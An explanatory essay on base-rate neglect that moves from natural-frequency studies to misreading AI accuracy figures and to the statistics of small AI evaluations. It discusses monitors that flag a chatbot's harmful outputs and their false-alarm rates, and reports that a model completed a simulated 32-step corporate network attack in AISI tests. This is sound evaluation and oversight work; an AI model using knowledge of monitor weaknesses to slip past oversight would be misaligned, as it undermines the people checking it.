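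Sirota's team also compared two kinds of training, one worded in chances and the other in frequencies, both with diagrams. Between 64% and 74% of the students solved problems afterwards, and about 55% did so a week later. The results were about five times as probable if the two wordings worked equally well as if they did not, which is only moderate evidence for the nested-sets account.

Counts also lose their general advantage when the question changes. In *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) asked for joint probabilities, such as the chance that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. When the information was in a two-by-two table, people did better with probabilities than with counts, because the probability table already contained the answer, while the table of counts required them to find two numbers and combine them. If people simply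 reasoned better with counts, counts should have helped here too. The result fits a simpler explanation, that people succeed more often when they need fewer steps to get from the information to the answer.

Together, these experiments support the claim that clear groups and fewer steps are enough to produce most of the benefit. They provide less evidence about evolution. People could be well adapted to learning from experience and still have no special ability to read counts on a page, because reading that 8 out of 10 women tested positive is very different from meeting ten women one at a time.

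### Strategies and expertise

Fenwick and colleagues think this dispute has drawn attention away from people who succeed with percentages. They propose that people learn a collection of reasoning methods through education and practice, and that natural frequencies and diagrams make some of these methods easier for beginners to use.

They rely partly on a study by Jan Woike and colleagues, who tried to match each of more than 10,000 answers to probability problems with one of six rules. The table applies these rules to the mammography problem.

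| Rule | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.8 ÷ 10.3 | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity alone ("representativeness") | 80% | 80% |
| Complement of the false-positive rate | 100% − 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Sensitivity minus the false-positive rate | 80% − 9.6% | 70.4% |
| Sensitivity times the base rate | 80% × 1% | 0.8% |
| Base rate alone | 1% | 1% |

The six rules accounted for about 64% of the answers, more than any single-process theory did. They also explain why some wrong answers are too low. In one of the business problems, 30% of a company's materials come from supplier A, and 15% of A's materials are defective, compared with 10% of the other supplier's. The chance that a defective item came from A is 39%. A person who gives the sensitivity as the answer will say 15%, which is much too low, although the same mistake in the mammography problem gives 80%, which is too high. Most of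 the managers' and students' wrong answers were too low.

We can't tell from a correct answer how someone reached it. Woike's team found that people who gave the Bayesian answer usually reported using all three numbers, but Fenwick and colleagues point out that these people may have combined the numbers without using the textbook formula. For example, they may have imagined a diagram they had learned to draw.

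The best evidence that knowledge matters comes from people with relevant training. In a study of advanced medical students, 73% solved problems using one kind of probability diagram and 70% using another. When the same diagrams showed counts instead of probabilities, 80% did. The diagrams already contained most of the arithmetic, so the students mainly had to identify the right numbers.

The proposal is more a research plan than a tested theory. Fenwick and colleagues had not yet published their own study of mathematical experts when they wrote the review, and they describe their families of methods as hypotheses. A theory that allows many methods can explain almost any answer unless it also predicts which method a person will choose. The researchers recognise this weakness and suggest comparing experts with beginners while recording how each group works through a problem.

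### Diagrams, wording and explanations

Other changes to a problem can help as much as stating it in counts. The table gives the share of people who answered correctly. The first three rows come from McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis and the last two from separate studies, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counts instead of probabilities | 4% | 24% |
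| A diagram added to probabilities | 4% | 26% |
| A diagram added to counts | 24% | 47% |
| Clearer wording | about 5% | over 40% |
| A reason for the false alarms | 16% | 42% |

Adding a diagram to a problem stated in probabilities helps about as much as stating the problem in counts without a diagram. With both counts and a diagram, nearly half of answers are correct. Alvitta Ottley and colleagues found that changing the wording also helped when they compared several versions of one problem without pictures.

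The last row shows a test of Krynski and Tenenbaum's theory that people use a number when they can see what causes it. When they told participants that harmless cysts can produce a positive mammogram, many more people answered correctly. In later experiments by Brett Hayes and colleagues, explaining what caused the false positives sometimes brought people's estimates closer to the right answer, but it did not reliably produce correct answers.

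### Training

Rewriting a problem helps people solve it, but training should also help them with problems that nobody has rewritten. In 2001 Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared two short courses. One taught people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule, and the other taught them to turn probabilities into counts and arrange these in a tree or grid. Almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Afterwards, people who took the first course got about 60% of answers right, and those who took the second got 75% to 90% right.

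The difference grew with time. Five weeks later, accuracy had fallen to about 20% among people who had learned the formula but remained high among those who had learned to use counts. However, when the researchers offered a reward for correct answers, people who had learned the formula stayed about 70% accurate, and some said they had practised to earn the bonus. They could evidently use the formula, but most people forgot it without practice.

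A one-hour class for medical students had similar results. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned to use counts solved a problem, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula. But counts did no better in a study of South Korean medical students. Both methods led to about 86% correct answers, and students who already knew the formula often did as well or better with more training in it. In a trial with 515 students of law and medicine, all four courses helped, but students who were already good at mathematics gained more, so such training may widen the gap between stronger and weaker students.

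People can also extend what they learn to harder problems. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues taught people to use counts for a single test with two possible results. Without further teaching, the participants correctly solved 81% of problems with two tests and 40% of problems in which one test had three possible results.

### Learning from outcomes

A doctor who overestimates what a positive test means might correct her mistake by seeing what happens to her patients. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether base-rate neglect persists when people can observe outcomes. They used the numbers from the cab problem in a neutral setting, with a base rate of 15% and a signal that was right 80% of the time, so the correct probability after a positive signal was 41%. In each of 200 rounds, participants gave their estimate and then saw the actual outcome. A record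 of all earlier outcomes stayed on screen.

More than half of the participants began by ignoring the base rate completely. The average estimate was 64% in the first round and still 54% in the last. Over 200 rounds, a participant would see about 58 positive signals, about 24 of them correct, so keeping count of how many were correct would usually have given a much better answer.

Another group did the same task without knowing the base rate or the signal's accuracy, so they could learn only from the outcomes. After 200 rounds their average estimate was 46%, closer to the correct figure than the average for people who had known both numbers from the start. The difference disappeared when Esponda and colleagues excluded everyone whose first answer had ignored the base rate.

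The researchers suspected that people who thought they had solved the problem saw no reason to learn from the outcomes, and tested this by changing the feedback.

| Feedback | Final average, people who knew the numbers | Final average, people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 54% | 46% |
| Outcomes and a message that the first answer was wrong | 43% | – |
| Outcomes and a running summary of how often each signal was right | 44% | 41% |

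A single message after the first round removed most of the error. In another experiment, participants could lock in their answer at any point and stop looking at outcomes. Half of those who knew the numbers stopped within 20 rounds, compared with 6% of those who did not. A person sees about six positive signals in 20 rounds. With so few, the standard error of the share that are correct is about 20 percentage points. People who ignored the base rate therefore often stopped before they had seen enough outcomes to correct themselves.

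Participants got feedback immediately and on every case, whatever they had decided. Few people get feedback this good outside a laboratory. A doctor may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home, and she is unlikely to hear straight away that her first estimate was wrong.

People can also learn the right answer without learning why it is right. At the end of the experiment, both groups received a new problem with a different base rate and accuracy. The people who had known the original numbers did better than the others, though they still neglected the base rate to some extent. The others had learned how often a particular signal was right, which helped little once the numbers changed.

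In *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023) tested whether people follow a simple rule, that a positive signal should raise an estimate and a negative one should lower it. Most people broke this rule at first but came to follow it after feedback. When the numbers changed, only half of those who had learned the rule still followed it.

### From written problems to later decisions

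There is good evidence that people can solve a textbook problem when the numbers are given as counts or shown with a diagram, and fair evidence that they can solve similar problems weeks after a short course. There is much less evidence that they make better decisions as a result. The training studies tested people on more written problems and did not check whether doctors gave patients better advice.

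Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, focus on ordinary problems rather than textbook ones. They argue that people already have rough versions of statistical rules but apply them only some of the time. For example, most employers would prefer a 20-minute interview to a 5-minute one because they realise that a short meeting can mislead them. Similarly, a grandfather would sound odd if he asked why he had three grandsons and no granddaughters, but not if he had nine grandsons and no granddaughters. People are more likely to reason statistically when they can see that chance is involved and how the sample arose.

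Nisbett and colleagues conclude that training in statistics makes people more likely to apply statistical reasoning to everyday problems and improves their answers. Their finding concerns how people reason about a problem, not what they do when something is at stake. People also still make large errors after training. The psychologists at the 1969 meetings knew a lot of statistics but still badly misjudged small samples. Players who learned from displays of dots to wait for more data did no better on written questions afterwards.

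Counts can hide the size of a sample. If researchers examined 103 women with positive mammograms and found cancer in 8, the standard error of that share is about 2.6 percentage points. But writers often produce natural frequencies by converting percentages, so "8 out of 103" may come from a study of 300 women or 300,000. Readers cannot tell how reliable the figure is unless the writer also gives the number of people in the study.

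Several medical organisations, including the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews research on treatments, now recommend natural frequencies. Readers are unlikely to work these out themselves. Only 18% of the Regensburg students did so when given percentages, though most of the students were training to teach mathematics. The benefit therefore depends on whether the writer of a medical leaflet, or of a report on an AI system's accuracy, includes the counts.

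## How do people misread an AI system's accuracy figure?

Suppose a company sells an AI monitor that flags a chatbot's harmful outputs. It catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, so the company advertises it as "99% accurate". A customer may conclude that any flag has a 99% chance of being right. That was true in the company's test, which used 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs. The monitor flagged 990 of the harmful outputs and 10 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its flags were right.

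Harmful outputs are much rarer in ordinary use. If 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, a million outputs include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless outputs, which adds 9,999 false alarms. So only 99 of its 10,098 flags, about 1%, are correct.

As with the crack detector, accuracy is the same in both settings. A monitor that never flagged anything would score even higher (99.99%), because it would be wrong only about the 100 harmful outputs. Suppose engineers improved the working monitor so that it still caught 99 harmful outputs but raised 99 false alarms per million outputs instead of 9,999. Half of its flags would be right, but it would still make 100 mistakes per million outputs (99 false alarms and one miss), as many as the monitor that never flags anything. The two monitors would have the same accuracy because a miss and a false alarm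 each count as one mistake.

Very different monitors can have the same accuracy, even on a single test set. All three monitors in the table score 99% when half of the outputs are harmful. The last three columns show each monitor's results for a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful.

| Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
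|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 0.01% | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% | 2% | 100 | 19,998 | 0.5% |

Machine-learning researchers also often report recall, which is another name for sensitivity, and precision, which is another name for positive predictive value. Precision depends on the base rate in the test, so the company could truthfully advertise 99% precision for a monitor whose flags will be right 1% of the time in use, where the base rate is much lower.

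### Twenty-five true alarms in 1,984

A heart-monitoring service in China had a similar problem. *Opportunistic Screening of Wolff-Parkinson-White Syndrome using Single-Lead AI-ECG Mobile System* (2025), a preprint, covers 3,566,626 recordings that an AI system had checked for several heart conditions. One was Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra electrical connection in the heart can cause sudden bouts of rapid heartbeat. Users requested a cardiologist's review of 48,104 of the recordings.

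| | Cardiologist confirmed the syndrome | Cardiologist did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the syndrome | 25 | 1,959 | 1,984 |
| AI did not flag it | 30 | 46,090 | 46,120 |
| Total | 55 | 48,049 | 48,104 |

Only 1.26% of flagged recordings showed the syndrome, which means there were about 78 false alarms for every true one. A flag was still informative, because a flagged recording was about 19 times as likely to show the syndrome as an unflagged one. Users asked for a review of about 12% of flagged recordings and 1.3% of the others. This was a sensible use of a weak alarm, although the figures don't measure how likely users thought they were to have the syndrome.

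The AI failed to flag 30 of the 55 cases of the syndrome that cardiologists confirmed. The researchers nevertheless take the low rate of confirmed cases among unflagged recordings, 0.065%, as evidence that the AI rarely misses the syndrome. That rate would be low for any rare condition, even if the AI missed most cases. Across all the reviewed recordings, the AI's accuracy for this syndrome was 95.9%, lower than the 99.9% that a system would have scored by never flagging it.

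Users chose which recordings to send for review, so these figures may not hold for all 3.5 million. Flagged recordings were more likely to get a review, which tends to make the AI look better at detecting cases than it is. But people with symptoms may have asked for reviews of recordings that the AI had passed, which would make it look worse.

### How people respond to a stated accuracy

Experiments on stated accuracy usually give people the same advice with different accuracy figures. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. People followed the model more often when the researchers said it was 90% or 95% accurate than when they said it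 was 60% or 70% accurate, although its predictions were the same.

When people had no other evidence about the model, its stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer. After they learned that the model was right on 80% of the first 20 cases, the stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4%.

More recent experiments have looked at whether the label helps people tell good advice from bad. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. The 94 participants in the main analysis, mostly students, saw predictions from one face-recognition program, labelled as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Its actual accuracy was about 93% under all three labels. The table converts the study's statistical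 results into the chance that a typical participant judged a typical pair correctly.

| Stated accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

The 95% label was close to the program's actual accuracy, but people who saw it were the worst at catching mistakes. When the program was right, they did only slightly better than the 70% group. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the three labels because the program was rarely wrong.

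Half of the pairs in this experiment showed two different men, but presumably far fewer than half of travellers use someone else's passport. Kokje and colleagues calculate that a 2% error rate at London's Heathrow Airport, which handles about 235,000 passengers a day, would mean 4,700 wrong identifications daily. If 1 passenger in 10,000 were an impostor and the program had a 2% error rate for both impostors and genuine travellers, it would catch about 23 impostors a day and wrongly stop about 4,700 other people. A border guard who had learned to trust the program on evenly split photographs would trust its alarms far too much.

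The wording of an accuracy figure can matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify tissue samples for an imaginary disease, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. They told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure. Students told the error rate followed fewer of the wrong suggestions than those told the accuracy rate. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later classified 25 samples without it.

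The two descriptions are equivalent, so at least one group did not use the figure as well as it could have. But earlier studies disagree about this effect. Vicente and Matute report that Kim and Song found no difference between "20% error" and "80% accuracy", although people who saw either figure trusted the AI less than people who saw none. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a general warning about AI errors gave some protection, but people with the AI's help still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

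Students could not tell from either wording which kind of mistake to expect. The AI's errors were all false positives for some students and all false negatives for others. Suppose half of 100 samples are diseased and all 20 errors are false positives. The AI will then call 70 samples positive, and 50 of those results (71%) will be correct, while all 30 of its negative results will be correct. A student who knew both error rates could accept every negative and check only the positives.

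People can also give an accuracy figure too little weight. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers. The researchers had told them that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%. If it did as well on these questions, participants who accepted all its answers would have scored about 76%. Explanations of the AI's answers made participants more confident but no more accurate. The reported statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants, so it is weak evidence about how common such under-reliance is.

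These studies show that people respond to a stated accuracy, but they don't show that people read it as the chance that a particular flag is right. To test that, researchers would have to change the base rate, keep the error rates the same, and ask how likely a flag is to be right. The closest evidence about professionals comes from ordinary medical tests. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, a 2026 study, found some base-rate neglect in many surgeons' answers. In one scenario, a suspected wrist fracture had a 5% prior probability. A positive result from a scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity raises that probability to only about 15%. The study did not test results from an AI system, but there is no obvious reason why the same surgeons would reason better about them.

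### Advice from a model trained on unbalanced data

A data set has class imbalance when some outcomes are much more common in it than others. This can make a model's accuracy look better than it is and can distort the model itself. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied how advice from such a model affects people who are prone to base-rate neglect.

The researchers created 300,000 artificial patients, each with a common cold, influenza or dengue (a viral disease spread by mosquitoes). They trained two models on about 107,000 of these patients each. The balanced model's training cases were split equally among the three diseases, while about 90% of the unbalanced model's were dengue. They then tested both models on the same set of cases, in which the three diseases were about equally common.

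| | Accuracy on its training data | Accuracy on the balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| Unbalanced model | 95.0% | 73.2% |
| Always answering "dengue", for the unbalanced model's data | about 90% | about 33% |

Anyone who compared the two models by their training accuracy would choose the worse one. An accuracy of 95.0% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "dengue", whatever the symptoms, would have scored almost as well (last row).

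The 46 participants, all living in the United Kingdom, saw none of these figures. They read that a company was testing two screening tools in Europe, and that the common cold is the most prevalent human disease, influenza is common, and dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Each participant then judged 120 patients, 60 with each model. For each patient, they saw the symptoms, chose a disease, read the model's advice and could change their answer. The researchers selected the advice so that each model was right exactly half the time, but the unbalanced model's advice heavily favoured dengue.

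The first set of results concerns when people followed the advice. The percentages are averages across participants.

| Situation | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right: participant adopted the advice | 55% | 12% |
| First answer right, advice wrong: participant kept the first answer | 58% | 75% |

People trusted the unbalanced model less, and von Felten and colleagues think this was because participants noticed that it leaned towards dengue. But participants were poor at judging when to distrust it. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice 25% of the time, and adopted right advice only 12% of the time. The researchers had registered their predictions about these measures in advance, which makes these results firmer than the rest of the study.

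The advice also changed how often participants diagnosed dengue instead of a cold. In the researchers' statistical model, participants made about 63 diagnoses of dengue for every 100 colds before the balanced model's advice and about 50 after it. With the unbalanced model's advice, the figure rose from about 70 to about 110. The balanced advice thus multiplied the odds of choosing dengue by 0.79, and the unbalanced advice multiplied them by about 1.58, a factor twice as large.

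With the unbalanced model, people also diagnosed dengue more often over time, even in the answers they gave before they saw the advice for that patient. With the balanced model, they diagnosed it less often over time. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that biased advice amplified base-rate neglect and balanced advice reduced it.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence about when people followed the advice. The researchers changed their analysis methods after registering the study, so they call these results exploratory. With only 46 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain. Their statistical model also appears to treat each person's 240 answers as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

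It is also unclear how much base-rate neglect there was for the advice to amplify. The researchers reasoned that people who ignored the base rates would choose the three diseases about equally often. Before the advice, participants chose influenza and colds about equally often but dengue less often, so by this standard they showed little neglect of the rarest disease's base rate. That standard is lenient, though. If the patients were ordinary Europeans with vague symptoms, 63 dengue diagnoses for every 100 colds would be far too many. But participants may have assumed that a study offering three diseases would include plenty of each, in which case their answers were reasonable.

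The increase over time may also have occurred because participants who kept reading that patients had dengue concluded that it was common among the patients in this study. They would then have learned a wrong base rate from bad advice, which is a different mistake from ignoring a base rate. Von Felten and colleagues acknowledge that other biases, such as anchoring on the AI's answer, could also explain part of the pattern.

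### Is over-reliance a form of base-rate neglect?

Over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's advice without properly checking it against other information, affects professionals as well as students. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians how they would treat patients who were struggling to breathe. When the AI was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without its help, but only 50% of the time if they saw its predictions. Hiding the wrong predictions recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they did without AI.

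*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues), a 2025 workshop paper, proposes that many such mistakes are a form of base-rate neglect. It treats the AI's output as evidence, like the witness's report in the cab problem. The user should start with a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule, using the system's recall and false-positive rate.

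The prior in this proposal is broader than a base rate because it includes whatever the user knows about the case apart from the AI's output. A doctor might start from the share of patients who have pneumonia and adjust it after an examination. Under this proposal, "base-rate neglect" also covers people who ignore their own observations.

This approach lets us criticise someone's reasoning even when nobody will ever learn the right answer, as with many decisions about hiring or social welfare. A common alternative is to match reliance to accuracy, so people accept about 80% of the advice from a system that is right 80% of the time. Mikhaylova and colleagues object that people also need to know which advice to accept. On yes-or-no questions, accepting a random 80% of the advice would be worse than accepting all of it, just as matching guesses to the 80% rate was in the seat-belt study.

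One proposed screen calculates the updated probability for the user, but its designers have not yet tested it in an experiment. The user first enters a prediction and its probability. The screen then shows the AI's prediction, along with the AI's recall and false-positive rate, and finally the updated probability. A slider lets the user see how the result changes with the prior.

The screen could help people who know the right prior but forget to use it, but not those whose prior already neglects the base rate. With a system that has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, a doctor who enters 50% for a disease that 1% of patients have will get 90%, the same answer as someone who ignores the prior. The calculation would also count the same evidence twice if the doctor and the AI had both looked at the same misleading X-ray. Some systems give a probability that already accounts for the base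 rate, and applying the base rate again would make it wrong.

The main rival explanation is deference: people accept the AI's answer because it comes from an AI, or to save effort, without weighing it as evidence. Both explanations predict that people will accept too many false alarms about rare events, so researchers cannot tell them apart by collecting more examples of over-reliance. But the explanations predict different answers when researchers change the system's error rates. In the table, a strong system flags 90% of true cases and 10% of the others, and a weak one flags 70% and 30%. Each cell gives the probability a person would assign to a flagged case being true.

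| How the person reasons | Strong system, base rate 10% | Strong system, base rate 50% | Weak system, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Bayes' rule | 50% | 90% | 21% |
| Ignores the base rate | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Defers to the AI | High | Equally high | Equally high |

Someone who ignores the base rate should still notice that the weak system is less reliable. The label experiments offer some support for this, since people followed a model more when its stated accuracy was higher. Deference alone cannot explain that result, but a mixture of deference and base-rate neglect could. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann in which an AI's predictions influenced people even when the researchers told them to ignore the predictions. That effect looks more like an automatic influence than a mistake in weighing evidence.

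Another test is to change the source of the advice. If people merely neglect the base rate, they should respond the same way to an AI, a human expert and a laboratory test with the same error rates. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* describes part of such a test. Participants diagnose a patient from one symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses, which they believe came from either human or AI clinicians. The symptom and each earlier diagnosis are all right 66.7% of the time, so each one doubles the odds of the disease it suggests. If the symptom suggests appendicitis and two earlier diagnoses suggest the other disease, the other disease has a 67% chance. Anyone who gives more weight to AI diagnoses than to equally accurate human ones is deferring to the AI. But this design cannot reveal base-rate neglect, because the only two possible diseases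 are equally likely. Researchers would also need to make one disease much rarer and see whether people's answers changed.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. This is limited evidence for the base-rate account, because experts may have better priors, as that account would suggest, or may just feel less need to defer.

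### What a useful accuracy report contains

A customer deciding how far to trust the monitor's flags needs both of its error rates and the share of outputs likely to be harmful. A report can combine these most clearly by giving the expected numbers of true and false flags, which spares readers most of the arithmetic. For example, it could state that the monitor misses 1% of harmful outputs and flags 1% of harmless ones, and that a million outputs will produce about 99 true flags, 9,999 false flags and one miss.

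The supplier will often be unsure of the base rate, and in that case the report should give a range. The figures below are for a million outputs, with the monitor's error rates unchanged.

| Harmful outputs | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

A customer can see that most flags will be false whichever row is correct. The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, so the customer can also plan how many people to hire to check them.

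*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that major studies of the tools American courts use to assess defendants before trial rarely give the positive predictive value at the score where a tool labels someone "high-risk". They usually give the AUC instead. For a tool that predicts violence, this is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to commit violence has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. The AUC measures how well the tool ranks people and does not depend on how common violence is, so a judge cannot use it to work out how many "high-risk" defendants would become violent.

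Readers given more than one figure may also focus on the wrong one. Yin and colleagues describe a survey by Kay and others about four imagined uses of AI, in which people cared more about recall than precision when they judged whether a system was good enough. That may be reasonable if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. But someone who considers only recall will overlook the 9,999 false flags.

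Some evidence suggests that people do take account of how often an AI's results are wrong when they are told. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors, judging radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided against the radiologist when no AI was involved, nearly 75% when an AI had found the bleed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. That 50% fell to a third when jurors also learned how rarely the AI's negative results were wrong.

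*If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the error rates the jurors saw. Some read that 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong, and others that 50% of its positive results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks such figures help radiologists because they remind jurors that AI makes mistakes. This makes sense for the 50% figure, which gives a radiologist good reason to doubt a flag, but less sense for the 1% figure, which suggests that the AI's negative results are very reliable. A simpler explanation is that jurors found the radiologist's mistake more excusable when such a reliable system had made it too. The jurors already knew that the patient had a bleed, so the experiment measured how they assigned blame, not whether they could estimate the chance that a flag was right.

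If people check the monitor's flags, the report should also cover their mistakes. The checkers will find about one harmful output in every 100 flags, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, individual labellers missed over half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Adding more labellers did not help, because a majority vote will usually miss a target that most labellers miss. A company that tests its checkers on a set where half of the items are harmful will therefore overestimate how many harmful outputs they catch in practice.

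Finally, the report should give the number of cases behind each error rate. The monitor's 1% false-positive rate came from 10 mistakes in 1,000 harmless outputs, and a different 1,000 could easily have produced 6 or 14. At the base rate of 1 in 10,000, those counts would mean about 6,000 to 14,000 false flags per million outputs.

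## What can a few trials show about an AI system?

Evaluators often have to judge an AI system from a few attempts at a hard task, because each attempt can use a lot of computing. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had finished it in 6 of 10.

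It looks as if the success rate doubled, but ten attempts leave a wide range of possible rates for each version.

| Version | Attempts that succeeded | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

An exact interval leaves out only the success rates that would make the result very surprising. If the first version's true rate were 7%, it would succeed three or more times in ten trials only about 2.5% of the time, and if the rate were 65%, it would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

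The two intervals overlap a great deal, but a direct comparison needs a test of the difference. Fisher's exact test starts from the totals, nine successes and eleven failures. If we dealt these 20 results at random into two groups of ten, the successes would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time, so p is 0.37. Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, but even a less conservative test gives about 0.18. After 3 successes in the first ten attempts, the newer version would have needed 9 in its own ten for a significant difference on Fisher's test.

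AISI's ten attempts were unlikely to produce a significant result even if the newer version was much better. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test would have only about a 12% chance of giving a significant result, which is called its power. Raising the power to 80% would take about 40 runs of each version by the usual formula, and closer to 50 for Fisher's test. The psychologists surveyed in 1969 greatly overestimated the chance that a small study would give a significant result, and someone with the same intuitions would expect far too much from ten more runs.

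Even if the difference between the versions isn't statistically significant, they may not be equally good. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian calculation for small tests. It starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. Applied to AISI's figures, it gives about a 90% chance that the newer version has the higher rate. We should therefore expect the newer version to do better, but we can't tell whether its rate is twice as high or only slightly higher.

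AISI also had evidence from a second simulation, Cooling Tower, that the newer version was stronger. That version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version had never completed it. If the first version also made ten attempts, this difference is not significant by itself (p = 0.21), but the two simulations together give a p of about 0.07, which is stronger evidence than either provides alone.

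### First successes and clean records

The first version's 3 successes in 10 left its success rate very uncertain, but they were important because they showed that a model could finish the attack. That had been an open question, and a single genuine success was enough to settle it. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At a rate of 7%, the bottom of the interval, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 30%, the chance would be 97%.

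The success shows only what the model can do under the test's conditions. AISI gave the model access to the simulated network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

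Failures are harder to interpret. The first version failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part that involved ordinary office computing. Its failure therefore doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of the same model completed the simulation.

A clean record over a few trials can't rule out a low failure rate. If an AI agent had a true failure rate of 5%, the chance that it would complete 60 independent trials without a serious mistake would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. Sixty clean trials are therefore just enough to rule out a failure rate of 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not one slightly lower. The rule of three gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate when no failures have occurred, which is 3 divided by the number of trials.

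| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An AI agent that fails on average once in every 100 uses has a 55% chance of completing 60 trials without a mistake. If a company then used it 10,000 times, it would fail about 100 times.

The true failure rate may be far below the limit. The probability of a high rate depends on the base rate of unreliable agents. Suppose one agent in ten fails in 5% of uses and the other nine fail in 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, an agent with 60 clean trials has only about a 0.5% chance of being one of the unreliable ones. But nobody knows the base rate for a new kind of system, so a cautious buyer has good reason to plan for a failure rate as high as the limit.

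The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and similar to real use. Sixty repetitions of one easy request would show only that the agent handles that request well.

### Runs and tasks

AISI's intervals have the same limitation, because all ten attempts used one simulation. The intervals describe how often each version would finish The Last Ones if AISI repeated the test under the same conditions. A thousand more runs would make them very narrow but would give no information about how often a version would succeed against other networks.

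METR, a research non-profit, gives each AI model six runs at each of its software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports OpenAI's GPT-5 results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who tested it on only one of these tasks could easily have concluded that it always succeeds or always fails.

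Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of variation. Miller works at Anthropic, and his article is the usual starting point for statistics on tests of language models. If an evaluator picks n tasks at random and runs each one K times, then

standard error = √((B + W/K)/n)

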